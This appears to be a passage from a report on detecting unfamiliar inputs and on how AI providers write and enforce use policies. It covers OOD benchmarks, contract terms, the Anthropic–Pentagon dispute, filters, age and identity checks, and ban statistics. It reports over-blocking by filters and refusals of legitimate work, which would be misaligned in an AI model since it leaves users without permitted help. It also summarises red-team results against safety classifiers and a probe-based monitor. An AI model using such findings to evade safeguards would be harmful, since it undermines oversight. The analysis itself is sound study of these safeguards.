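A developer can collect familiar examples but not every kind of unfamiliar one. Fang and colleagues studied whether a detector can learn from familiar examples alone and work for any kind of unfamiliar input. They proved that it cannot if familiar and unfamiliar inputs may overlap, because the same input could then come from either group. They also proved that learning can fail even without overlap, and concluded that nobody should expect one detector to work everywhere.

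Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) strengthened the second result in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*. They showed that keeping the two groups separate is not enough, even if the detector can use as many training examples as it needs. Any finite set of examples is compatible with infinitely many boundaries, and an unfamiliar input could lie in the gap between two familiar ones.

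They also proved that detection can work if unfamiliar inputs always lie more than some known distance from familiar ones. A detector can then accept everything within that distance of a training example and reject the rest. It will never accept an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer as the training set grows. This is in effect the nearest-neighbour score with k set to 1. If the familiar region also has a known maximum size, the developer can work out in advance how many examples are enough.

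In practice, nobody supplies that distance. The assumption is plausible if an apple-sorting machine might encounter stones, but much less plausible if it might encounter a slightly different variety of apple.

### Benchmark results

Researchers call inputs near or far according to how closely they resemble the training data. *OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2023) reports a large gap in detection performance between the two in tests using CIFAR-10 (small images in ten classes) and ImageNet (larger photographs in 1,000 classes). The figures are AUROC percentages.

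| Score | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 88.0 | 90.7 | 76.0 | 85.2 |
| Energy | 87.6 | 91.2 | 75.9 | 89.5 |
| Mahalanobis | 84.2 | 89.7 | 55.4 | 74.3 |
| Nearest neighbour | 90.6 | 93.0 | 71.1 | 90.2 |

The nearest-neighbour score was the best of these four on CIFAR-10. On near inputs for ImageNet, softmax beat it, and the Mahalanobis score was little better than guessing. None of the four reached the 99 per cent that the detector in the base-rate example would need under the bell-curve assumption.

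Li and colleagues tested logit scores on 14 ImageNet models at a threshold that a developer might choose, one that accepts 95 per cent of familiar images. On average, this threshold also accepted more than 60 per cent of unfamiliar images. If 1 per cent of inputs were unfamiliar, fewer than 8 per cent of such a detector's alarms would be correct.

They attribute the failures to what classifiers learn. A network trained to tell aeroplanes, cats and trucks apart does not need features that distinguish cats from dogs. When they tested such a network on dogs, the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of only 54 per cent. Logit scores have a different weakness. A model can have low confidence on a familiar photograph of several objects because more than one label is right, yet it may be as confident on an unfamiliar striped pattern as on its own classes.

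Adding a class for "anything else" helps only if the developer guesses well what else the model will encounter. Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of other things. It could then reject bottles and cans but not hamsters. Another method, outlier exposure, trains the model to make low-confidence predictions on a collection of unfamiliar images. It improved detection on most of Li and colleagues' tests of new classes, but reduced the model's accuracy on altered images of familiar objects by more than 10 per cent.

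Detectors do not always work better on more accurate models. In *One Model, Many Behaviors*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet models that had the same architecture but were trained differently. Average detection improved with accuracy up to 76 per cent, the accuracy of the standard model, then declined slightly. Some training methods that raise accuracy, such as blending pairs of images, also make the logits of familiar and unfamiliar inputs more alike. A developer who updates a model therefore has to test its detector again, even if the new model is more accurate.

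Detecting unfamiliar inputs remains a problem with specialised data. For *ICONIC-444*, Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger (2026) photographed more than 3.1 million objects, including 12 types of wheat, with a prototype industrial sorting machine. They tested 22 detectors on these images and concluded that reliable detection was still unsolved, even for inputs very unlike the training data. *Beyond Toy Benchmarks* (Shah, 2026) reported better results on photographs of plant disease. The best of six methods trained the model further so that familiar and unfamiliar images had different energies. This beat the softmax score without reducing accuracy on familiar images, but it requires retraining the model, which a deployer who buys a finished product usually cannot do.

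### Language and vision-language models

The same scores can fail completely on text, rejecting unfamiliar examples no more often than familiar ones. Li and colleagues trained BART, an older language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. It was right about 96 per cent of familiar examples. A detector using logit scores, with a threshold that accepted 95 per cent of familiar text, also accepted more than 95 per cent of the examples from one outside dataset and more than 92 per cent from another.

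One of those datasets, SNLI, contains the same kind of question about simpler sentences, so BART may have answered many of its examples correctly. Accepting the ones it answered correctly is a mistake if the aim is to detect unfamiliar text, but not if the aim is to catch wrong answers.

A general language model's training data are so broad that it is hard to name an input clearly outside them. A deployer can instead collect examples from its own application and treat those as the familiar data, for instance to keep a chatbot to one subject. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, reports that further training on familiar examples can make a language model better at distinguishing them from unfamiliar ones. It also describes methods that use a language model's general knowledge to help an image system recognise unfamiliar objects without any real examples of them. This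 could ease the shortage of unfamiliar data, though the language model may not predict the objects that the system encounters.

Large models that accept both images and text still lose accuracy on unfamiliar images. In *OODBench* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4o answered about 87 per cent of familiar cases correctly, 75 per cent of one unfamiliar set and 59 per cent of a harder one. Guessing would score 50 per cent. Google's Gemini scored 77 and 57 per cent on the two unfamiliar sets. Step-by-step reasoning lowered its first score and raised its second, both to 69 per cent. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and newer models may do better. A deployer would also need to know whether the model's confidence fell along with its accuracy, which the test did not measure. If confidence did not fall, a detector based on it would accept the extra errors.

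Larger vision models learn more of the features that detectors need, but the improvement with size is slow. Li and colleagues tested models up to a very large one trained on images from across the internet. They trained a simple classifier on that model's features, using labelled examples of both familiar images and unfamiliar images that resembled them, and its AUROC still stayed below 95 per cent. No score computed from the same features should be expected to do better on those images.

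### What a detector can support in a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by documents and test results, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A detector can support a narrow claim within that argument, for example that the system rejects images with a certain level of sensor noise. The developer has to state the threshold, the kinds of change tested, the miss rate and the false positive rate, using figures from the setting where the system actually operates. The runway results would support such a claim for strong noise but not for frosted blur.

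The model may still be wrong about an image that the monitors accept. If such an error could cause an accident, the developer needs another protection that does not depend on the same image, such as a second sensor or a pilot who can see the runway. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance propose combining evidence about the model, its data and the current weather in a network of probabilities, which gives a running estimate of safety and its uncertainty. This makes the assumptions easier to inspect, but the accuracy of the estimate still depends on the quality of the test results used to produce it.

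Aviation shows how much evidence regulators may want. Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026) report in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* that guidance from the European aviation regulator EASA covers monitoring of a model's inputs, its outputs and its internal picture of the situation. To monitor the internal picture, they broke a runway model's features into 512 components. They separated components that stayed the same across four image sources, such as those for runway edges, from components that reflected a source's visual style. Their monitor uses 34 of these to judge whether the model has found enough of the runway to be trusted, and it reached an AUROC of 96 per cent on an artificial dataset. Their definition of "out of model scope" differs from Guérin and colleagues' because a model can find the right features and still place the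 runway a few pixels off. At a distance of several kilometres, an error of more than two pixels can shift the estimated position by hundreds of metres.

A detector can be more useful for groups of inputs than for single ones. Hodge and colleagues argue that a safety case must include evidence that the system will remain safe throughout its working life, so developers need to notice when its surroundings change. Suppose a hospital uses a program to read scans, and its detector normally flags 5 per cent of them, or about 50 in a week of 1,000. Chance alone would rarely push the number above 65. If the detector flags 120 in the week after the hospital replaces a scanner, something has almost certainly changed, even if nobody can tell which of the 120 readings are wrong. The hospital can then have a radiologist check a sample of scans, including some that the detector accepted, before it relies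 on the program again.

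## What use policies for general AI models require

It is hard to define which inputs are unfamiliar to a general language model, so providers set many of the limits on these models by contract. The force of a use policy depends on who agreed to it and whether the provider can detect a breach.

### Four ways to bind a customer

Most people accept a use policy when they open an account, because the terms of service contain it or refer to it. Large customers can negotiate their own contracts with different limits, and these contracts are often confidential. Deployers that build products on a model accept the provider's terms and may have to pass the restrictions on to their own customers. Developers that let people download a model's weights, the numbers set during training, can put restrictions in the copyright licence.

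| Legal form | Who accepts it | Who can enforce it | Likely remedies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Terms of service | Account holder | Provider | Warning, slower service or suspension; in theory, a claim for damages |
| Negotiated contract | Company or public body | Provider | Whatever the contract allows, such as termination or payment for losses |
| Passed-on terms | Deployer's customer | Deployer, since the provider usually has no contract with that customer | Deployer cuts off the customer, or provider cuts off the deployer |
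| Open-weight licence | Whoever downloads the model | Holder of any rights in the weights | End of the licence, then a claim for infringement or breach of contract |

Providers rarely need a court while they control access to the model, because they can close a customer's account. Suing for damages is less useful, since a provider may lose nothing when a customer misuses its model. If a letting agency uses the model to screen tenants in a way the policy forbids, the rejected tenant suffers the harm but usually has no right to enforce the agency's contract with the provider. The policy may still matter if the tenant sues the provider, which can cite the agency's breach in its defence.

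A developer's restrictions can also go unenforced when another company distributes its model. Klyman found in *Acceptable Use Policies for Foundation Models* (2024) that cloud companies distributing other developers' models have their own policies, which differ from the developers'. Amazon's cloud service offered models from seven developers, including Amazon. Anthropic's policy matched each of the other six developers' policies on fewer than 60 per cent of the study's categories. Two policies matched on a category if both banned the use or neither did. Klyman saw little evidence that distributors had built the tools to apply each developer's rules separately.

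### The terms in November 2025

*Regulatory gray areas of LLM Terms* (Davidson, Burnat and colleagues, 2026) compared the terms that five providers had on their websites in November 2025. The table covers four of those providers. DeepSeek also publishes the weights of its models, but the terms here are for its services.

| Subject | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google | DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical or legal advice | Requires appropriate professional input | Requires appropriate professional input | Restricted in its wider API terms, but not in its generative AI policy | Requires appropriate professional input |
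| Consequential decisions and human review | Human review in areas such as jobs, housing, credit, insurance and policing | Human involvement, and disclosure to the people affected, in areas such as jobs, housing, insurance and healthcare | Has requirements for high-risk uses | No specific requirements |
| Minors | Detailed child-safety rules; minimum age 13 | Detailed child-safety rules; anyone under 18 is a child, whatever local law says | Brief, broad child-safety rules | Brief, broad rules; 18 or the country's minimum age |
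| Military and security use | No weapons development; national-security and intelligence uses need OpenAI's approval | No weapons development; extensive limits on surveillance | No specific weapons clause; one clause on tracking people without consent | No specific weapons or surveillance clause |

The fifth provider, xAI, had one clause on high-stakes automated decisions. The terms had not changed by January 2026, but providers revise them often, so a deployer should check the current text. A use can be prohibited even if no clause names it, because all five companies prohibited illegal activities, which would cover many uses of a model to make weapons.

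Some clauses are hard for customers to apply even after reading them. OpenAI required approval for national-security work, but Davidson and colleagues found no direct link for requesting it. Anthropic's ban on systems that infer people's emotions, except for medical or safety reasons, could rule out ordinary psychological research. Google spread its rules over several documents, so it was difficult to tell which applied to its Gemini models. A cautious researcher may therefore give up a legitimate project, and no provider's log would record this false block.

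### Forbidden uses and untested uses

Providers forbid some uses because they are harmful and restrict others because the model may perform poorly at them. A provider that advises against using its model for diagnosis might drop that advice after good clinical trials, but no test result would lead it to allow child grooming. Both kinds of restriction often appear in the same document, so customers need to check which kind applies to their use.

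Developers often put warnings about untested uses in a model card, a document published with a model that describes its intended uses and limitations. Klyman points out that a model card is not an enforceable contract. Microsoft, for example, released its small language model Phi-2 under the MIT licence, which has no restrictions on use, but the model card put "direct adoption for production tasks without evaluation" outside the project's scope. A company could therefore have used Phi-2 to answer patients' questions without evaluating it first, and would not have breached the licence.

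A policy that permits a task, even with conditions, does not show that the model is accurate at that task. Suppose a letting agency uses a model to screen 1,000 applications and a member of staff reviews every result. If the model gets 100 wrong and the reviewer catches 60 of those, 40 applicants still receive the wrong decision, even though the agency has met the requirement for human review. To find out its error rate, the agency would have to test the model and the reviewer together on past applications whose correct outcome it knows.

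Marketing can make these limits even less clear. OpenAI's service terms described its services as "not intended for use in the diagnosis or treatment of any health condition". On 7 January 2026 it launched ChatGPT Health, reporting that over 230 million people a week asked ChatGPT about health and wellness, a figure that measures demand rather than the accuracy of the answers. Anthropic's terms classed healthcare as high-risk, but that month it announced Claude for Healthcare, promoting it for uses such as coordinating patients' care. Davidson and colleagues see a tension between the products and the terms. The products do not necessarily breach the terms, since general health information is different from a diagnosis and Anthropic allowed healthcare uses with human oversight. But marketing helps define a system's intended purpose, so a company that advertises a health product will find it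 harder to dismiss medical questions as misuse.

### Klyman's count and the missing enforcement data

Klyman collected 30 developers' policies as of April 2024 and found 127 distinct restrictions. Anthropic had the most, with 69, and the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi had the fewest, with six. Misinformation and harassment each appeared in 26 policies, but only eight restricted medical advice and seven restricted weapons.

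These counts measure how specific the policies were, not how strict they were. All 30 developers prohibited illegal content, so a short policy could cover many of the uses that a longer one listed separately. Developers of open-weight models had 24.5 restrictions on average, compared with 20 for the others. Klyman suggests that a long list may have fewer drawbacks for these developers because they often cannot enforce it against individual users.

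Developers disclosed little about enforcement. Of the 14 that contributed to transparency reports, ten gave some general information about it, eight disclosed whether users could appeal, and seven disclosed whether they gave users a reason for enforcement action. Google disclosed that it had taken no action under its generative AI policy. Nobody can calculate the rates of missed breaches or false blocks without knowing the number of breaches, the number of penalties and the share of penalties that were mistaken, which these disclosures don't provide.

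In January 2026, Davidson and colleagues were still asking how companies enforce their terms. Their main example was xAI's chatbot Grok, which users were asking to undress women and children in photographs. They cite a count of at least 20,000 images since 25 December 2025. xAI's terms prohibited sexualised images of children but had no specific clause on intimate images of adults made without their consent. Users, rather than xAI's own checks, appear to have revealed the problem.

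### Anthropic and the Department of War

A customer who dislikes a use policy normally has to accept it or find another supplier. In 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, tried to make Anthropic change its policy. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, which ruled largely in Anthropic's favour, is the most detailed public account of the dispute.

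Since March 2025 the Department had been using Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national-security work, through partner companies. These partners had accepted a looser policy than the public one. It allowed, for example, analysis of foreign intelligence and offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The court described this policy as "a purely contractual limit". Anthropic could not see the Department's prompts, and it could not change a model or shut it down after deployment. A monitor scored prompts for risk, but it could not intervene, and Anthropic had no access to the scores. Anthropic might therefore never have found out if the Department had broken the rules.

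In autumn 2025 the Department told Anthropic to drop its restrictions and allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to remove most of them but insisted on keeping the two prohibitions. Its reasons involved both kinds of limit. It believed that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably enough, given how serious a mistake could be. On surveillance, it argued that existing law did not account for what AI makes possible, so a lawful use could still be harmful, and that Claude might gather more information about Americans than its user intended. It also said that dropping the two prohibitions would go against its values. It offered to help the Department move to another supplier.

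The Department held that the military should decide how to use its tools within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, wrote that Anthropic wanted a role in approving operational decisions. He later explained that Anthropic had said at a December 2025 meeting that the Department would have to call it in real time for an exception to one of the prohibitions. The court found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its use policy.

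Both descriptions of that offer are understandable. An exception by telephone is more flexible than an absolute ban, but an officer waiting for an answer during an operation would experience it as a veto. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank that supported the government in court, argues that a company should not become embedded in military systems while keeping "a private veto over lawful operations". This argument is stronger when replacing the supplier would take months, but weaker when the customer knew about the limits from the start, as the Department did.

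On 24 February 2026 Pete Hegseth, the Secretary of War, gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk, or might use the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused on 26 February. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do business with the company. In early March the Department formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a legal category Congress created for adversaries who might sabotage military computer systems.

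On 27 August Judge Rita Lin ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, denied it due process and exceeded its powers under the procurement statute. She noted that the government had stopped arguing that Anthropic could interfere with a deployed model. It argued instead that Anthropic might supply a sabotaged new version, although the Department and its cloud providers test each version before approving it. The day after the designation, Michael had emailed Anthropic that the two sides were "very close" to agreement. The court's final order permanently blocks the measures but leaves the Pentagon free to stop using Claude (Popular AI, *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude*, 2026).

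Anthropic lost a parallel case about a separate exclusion under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April, the federal appeals court in Washington refused to suspend this exclusion, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court weighed the financial risk to one company against judicial interference in military procurement "during an active military conflict". On 25 September it upheld the exclusion by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the Department's decision, according to Stanciuc's *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic* (2026).

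Bloomberg Government reported in *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* that the two judges who later formed the majority stressed at the May hearing that AI models are unpredictable. Anthropic had given a similar reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. Unpredictability is a good reason for caution with any language model, but it does not explain why the Department should exclude only Anthropic. In the California case, the government conceded that Claude was no riskier than other models of its kind, which left its lack of trust in the company as the main reason for the exclusion.

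On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). Morse considered a rehearing likely because the court had reversed rulings that favoured the government in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). As of early December 2026, the court does not appear to have decided on the request.

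OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon around the time the Pentagon broke with Anthropic. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed as "safety theater" in a memo to staff. The California order does not set out the agreement's terms, so it is unclear from the order whether OpenAI accepted weaker limits than Anthropic wanted.

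The dispute shows that a use policy does little to restrict a customer with other suppliers. Anthropic was able to withhold its consent, but Hegseth told the company that many other vendors had never raised such concerns. If one of them allows a use that Anthropic prohibits, the customer can use that vendor's model instead.

### Licences on downloadable weights

Anthropic could at least refuse to supply the Department with its next model. A developer that has published a model's weights cannot take them back, and people can run the model on their own computers, where the developer cannot see the prompts or answers.

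The legal basis for enforcing use policies on open-weight models is also uncertain. Their licences usually rely on copyright, but Klyman notes that it is unclear whether copyright protects model weights. A developer could argue that the licence is also a contract, but would still have to identify the user and prove what they did. Under some licences, a person who passes the model on has no duty to enforce the restrictions, and according to one legal analysis that Klyman cites, the original developer cannot sue the next recipient. It is also unclear how to combine two models' policies when someone merges the models.

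The restrictions may therefore affect careful users most, since a fraudster running Llama 2 on a home computer would have little reason to read the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 2 prohibited uses that risked death or injury and were related to operating "heavy machinery", a term it did not define. Klyman gives the example of a robotics company that uses the model to turn spoken instructions into commands for a robot. The company might be in breach, and a cautious lawyer might tell it to choose another model.

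Still, licences influence companies that have assets and contracts to lose. Meta also required users to cover its costs if a third party made a claim over their use of Llama, which gives a business a financial reason to check how its staff use the model. Standard licences can apply the same restrictions to many models. By 2024, more than 3,000 models on the sharing site Hugging Face used the Llama 2 licence.

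Some restrictions are easier to check than others. Alibaba Cloud's licence for its Qwen-VL model restricted companies with more than 100 million users, and a company that large can't easily hide its size. Cloud companies that run open-weight models for customers can also help developers enforce restrictions by closing the accounts of customers who break them. Someone who has downloaded the weights can avoid that control by running the model on their own hardware.

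## Enforcing use policies through filters, account checks and access limits

A provider that runs a model on its own computers can check every request. It can ask users who they are, read their questions and the model's answers, and close their accounts. These measures work fairly well when the text itself breaks the use policy, but the provider learns much less about why someone wants an answer or what they do with it.

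### One request through a hosted model

Suppose a manager pastes an applicant's CV into a chatbot and asks for a five-line summary. The use policy requires a person to check AI output before it affects a hiring decision. The manager copies the unchecked summary into a shortlisting form, and the applicant is not offered an interview because the summary left out a qualification.

| Stage | Evidence the provider has | What it cannot know |
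|---|---|---|
| Account eligibility | Sign-up and payment details, location, stated or estimated age | Whether the account holder is the person typing |
| Input check | The question and the CV | Why the manager wants a summary |
| Trained refusal | The conversation so far | Whether what the manager says about the task is true |
| Output check | The answer, often read together with the question | Where the answer goes next |
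| Review across requests | The account's history and its links to other accounts | What the manager does on other services |
| Warning, suspension or appeal | The flagged conversations and the manager's explanation | Whether the explanation is honest |

The input check is usually a classifier, a model that estimates how likely a text is to belong to a forbidden category. The system blocks the request if the estimate exceeds a threshold. Developers also train the main model to refuse certain requests. OpenAI warns approved security researchers that a separate check may still stop their requests, slow them down or send them to a different model, and that the model may still reply but decline to help. An output check can cut off an answer while the model is still writing it.

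Reviewing many requests together can reveal misuse that is invisible in any one of them. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three AI laboratories, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of holding more than 16 million exchanges with its model Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and using the answers to train their own models, a technique called distillation. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could also reach. Anthropic discovered the campaigns only after its account and regional checks had let the accounts in.

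The manager's request would probably pass every stage, because summarising a CV is an ordinary task and the breach happens in a form that the provider never sees.

### False refusals and computing cost

Anthropic uses classifiers to guard Claude against requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a test of them on 5,000 random conversations from Claude's website. The classifiers raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 conversations, and increased the computation needed to run the model by 23.7 per cent.

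In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) tested successors that need less compute. The older system used separate classifiers for the request and the answer, while the newer ones use an exchange classifier, which reads the answer together with the request. Testers looked for methods that would make the guarded model answer eight forbidden questions. A method counted as a serious success if it worked on more than five of them, with answers at least half as detailed as those of an unguarded model.

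| Design | Test requests | Serious successes | Successes per million requests | Computing cost (older system = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 19 | 1 |
| One exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 9 | 1.5 |
| Two exchange classifiers in stages | 569,000 | 5 | 9 | 0.28 |

The newer designs look about twice as robust, but there were so few successful attacks that the difference could be chance. Expert testers outside the main programme also found broadly effective methods against the two-stage system.

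The two-stage system saves money by screening all traffic with a small classifier and sending only about a tenth of it to a larger one. The small classifier costs about a third as much to run as the larger one, so the pair costs roughly 43 per cent as much as using the larger one on everything (0.33 + 0.10). The small classifier can be over-cautious because its false alarms lead to a second check instead of a refusal.

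The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe. This reuses activations, the numbers that the main model computes anyway while writing its answer:

**estimated chance of harm = σ(w · a + b)**

Here, a is the list of activations, w and b are values learned in training, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. During training, the developers average the probe's scores over several consecutive tokens (words or parts of words) so that one odd word does not cause a whole conversation to be flagged.

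The final system costs over 40 times less to run than the single exchange classifier and about 27 times less than the older system. Anthropic tried it on live traffic without letting it block anything, and it flagged 0.05 per cent of that traffic. In more than 1,700 hours of testing, nobody found a method that drew fully detailed answers to all eight questions. Cunningham and colleagues, all at Anthropic, still caution that no defence is perfectly robust.

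The 0.05 per cent flag rate includes correct flags, so the rate of false blocks on that traffic should be lower. But it is an average over all users, most of whom never ask about pathogens or toxic chemicals, so a virologist probably gets flagged far more often. The figures also cover only weapons, and filters for harassment or fraud may do worse because acceptable and forbidden texts can look much more alike.

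Independent evidence is less precise. Lan Gao and colleagues at the University of Chicago analysed the policies of 14 generative AI tools and more than a thousand Reddit posts about how those tools moderate content. Users generally thought the tools blocked obviously malicious content well. They also reported that identical requests had different outcomes, sometimes apparently depending on the account. Fiction writers complained that the tools blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories.

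People with a grievance are more likely to post about it, so the study cannot show how often requests are wrongly blocked. It does report that one user was so wary of setting off arbitrary warnings that they didn't use the tool, a harm that no refusal rate includes.

### Estimating a user's age

OpenAI began rolling out age prediction in January 2026 (OpenAI, *Our approach to age prediction*, 2026). Since August, it has placed users it estimates are under 18 in a more restricted version of its chatbot (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*, 2026). It also places users who give an age between 13 and 17 in this version.

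OpenAI's *Age prediction in ChatGPT* lists some of the evidence used to predict a user's age: the general topics they discuss, the times of day they use the chatbot, how they use the account and how long it has existed. This evidence doesn't prove anyone's age, because a teacher who prepares lessons every evening may discuss the same subjects at the same hours as a pupil doing homework.

ChatGPT's age-detection system misclassifies both minors and adults. The Decoder, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that it had classified about 12 per cent of minors as adults. With roughly 100 million users under 18 a week, that would be about 12 million people. The figure dates from before the August launch, and OpenAI may have improved the system since. TechRadar's *ChatGPT's new age-detection feature is misfiring* describes adults stuck in the teenage version. A stricter threshold would catch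 more minors but misclassify more adults.

Outsiders cannot tell how well OpenAI has balanced the two. Common Sense Media's *What we still need to know about the new ChatGPT for Teens* points out that nobody outside the company knows how often it detects teenagers who are logged out or have given a false age.

Protections for teenagers can fail even when the system has the user's correct age. Fowler (2026), in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts*, reports tests by an institute at Common Sense Media. Some safeguards worked, but when testers posing as teenagers on accounts linked to a parent discussed self-harm or hiding an eating disorder for as long as an hour, the parent received no alert.

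Adults placed in the teenage version can keep using it, or prove their age to Persona, an outside verification company, with a live selfie, a government ID or both. Persona deletes the images within seven days, and OpenAI receives only a date of birth or an estimated age. OpenAI then stops running age prediction on the account, so adults who don't want their habits analyzed can verify their age instead. OpenAI has called its approach "a privacy compromise for adults" but a worthwhile one, according to 404 Media's *ChatGPT Will Guess Your Age and Might Require ID for Age Verification*.

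### Identity, ownership and location

OpenAI and Anthropic now ask some customers to prove who they are. OpenAI says in *Why am I being asked to verify my identity?* that it cannot make exceptions. Techzine's *Anthropic may require identity verification for Claude use* reported that Anthropic revised its privacy policy from 8 July 2026 to allow identity checks on its free and paid consumer plans but not on business subscriptions.

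Under Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude*, an individual needs a physical government ID and may have to take a selfie. Someone verifying an organisation also supplies its legal name, address and registration number. Persona collects and holds the images, but Anthropic decides how long to keep them and can view them, for instance when it reviews an appeal. The check can establish that a company exists and that a real person applied on its behalf, but not what the company's staff will ask Claude to do.

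Regional limits depend on ownership as well as location. Anthropic's list of supported countries leaves out China and Russia. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) extended the limit to organisations anywhere that are controlled by companies from unsupported regions, including those more than 50 per cent owned by such companies. If a company headquartered in Shanghai owns 60 per cent of a firm in Singapore, for example, the firm cannot use Claude, even if all its staff live in Singapore. Anthropic cannot identify a firm's owners from its internet address, so it needs company records.

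The checks may also exclude people who meet the written conditions. Meduza's *Claude users say their accounts were banned after verification* (2026) collected complaints from Russian citizens living in New Zealand, Georgia and Armenia. One man in New Zealand, a supported country, had a four-year visa and a paid subscription. He said Anthropic charged him and, two days later, blocked him immediately after he uploaded his Russian passport.

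Some holders of Chinese passports said they kept their Claude accounts, while others said they passed one check and lost access later, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access*. Anthropic's regional policy does not mention citizenship, so if the company blocked users because of their passports, it did so wrongly under its own rules. Nobody outside the company can confirm that passports were the reason, because the reports come from the users themselves and Anthropic had not commented.

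When a rule depends on where someone lives, a passport is poor evidence. A visa or a recent utility bill would be better, but the user would have to hand over still more personal information.

### Wider access for vetted security researchers

Some professionals need answers that a provider would refuse to give most people. A security engineer who wants to repair a program and a criminal who wants to break into it may both ask a model to find its weaknesses. A filter cannot tell the two requests apart by their wording, so the provider uses evidence about the person asking.

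OpenAI planned to admit thousands of individuals and hundreds of security teams to its Trusted Access for Cyber programme. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described the plan as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them. Applicants go through a government ID check and "know your customer" checks, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*.

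The programme, now also called Daybreak, has two levels, Blue and Red. Approved Blue users get fewer refusals from two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but OpenAI's Astra model keeps its normal safeguards for customers without Red access. Individual members also need a paid plan and a physical security key, a small device that makes the account harder to hijack. Existing members had until 1 October 2026 to meet the security requirements.

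OpenAI still blocks approved members' requests that look high-risk, offensive or too ambiguous. Members may test only systems that they own or have permission to test, but an ID check cannot confirm who owns the system named in a request.

After finding a technical fault in its verification process, OpenAI removed access from the affected individual Blue accounts, apologised and invited their holders to reapply, without guaranteeing approval. The programme also isn't available in every region. A researcher who loses access during an investigation may have to switch to a less suitable model, possibly one with fewer safeguards.

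### Suspensions and successful appeals

The July edition of Anthropic's *System Trust and Reporting* (2026) gives the company's latest enforcement figures. The January edition gives the number of bans for the previous half-year, and *Public Data. Public Sources*, from the campaign site No AI Lockout, reproduces the appeal figures for that period.

| Anthropic's figures | July–December 2025 | January–June 2026 |
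|---|---|---|
| Accounts banned | 1.45 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 52,000 | 398,000 |
| Bans overturned | 1,700 | 42,000 |
| Overturned bans as a share of appeals | 3.3% | 10.6% |
| Overturned bans as a share of all bans | 0.12% | 0.37% |

Bans rose almost eightfold, but that does not show that Anthropic caught a larger share of violations, since nobody knows how many it missed. The number could rise because Anthropic detected more misuse, misuse increased, Claude gained users or the company banned more innocent people. The total also combines different offences, as Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* lists repeated policy violations, signing up from an unsupported location and other breaches of the terms as reasons for a ban. It also counts accounts rather than the people or organisations behind them. Anthropic says the 24,000 accounts in the distillation case belonged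 to only three organisations.

Comparisons with earlier periods are even less certain. Anthropic (2025) reported 690,000 bans and 35,000 appeals for the first half of 2025, but described only enforcement of its usage policy. Later editions also mention its terms of service and regional policy, so the figures may not cover the same things.

A provider could estimate the share of violating accounts it catches by reviewing a random sample of the accounts it has not banned. Suppose, with invented figures, that a service with 100 million accounts correctly bans 1 million, and reviewers find violations in 20 of 10,000 randomly chosen remaining accounts. That suggests the provider missed about 200,000 violating accounts and caught roughly 83 per cent. However, reviewers would have to read the private conversations of thousands of innocent users, and they would still miss the manager with the CV.

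Successful appeals are an equally poor measure of wrongful bans. If every unappealed ban was correct, the 42,000 reversals in early 2026 might be nearly the full number of wrongful bans. If unappealed bans were wrong as often as appealed ones, the total would be about 1.2 million. The true number is probably in between, because people who know they broke the rules have less reason to appeal.

Some wrongly banned users may also appeal and lose. Meduza quotes a letter from Anthropic that a banned user in Georgia published on Reddit. The letter cited a large number of signals that broke the usage policy but did not specify a violation, which makes the accusation hard to rebut. The Chicago researchers also found that appeals could be very slow. They recommended that providers explain their decisions better and, where possible, warn users instead of blocking them.

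### Ordinary answers in unsuitable decisions

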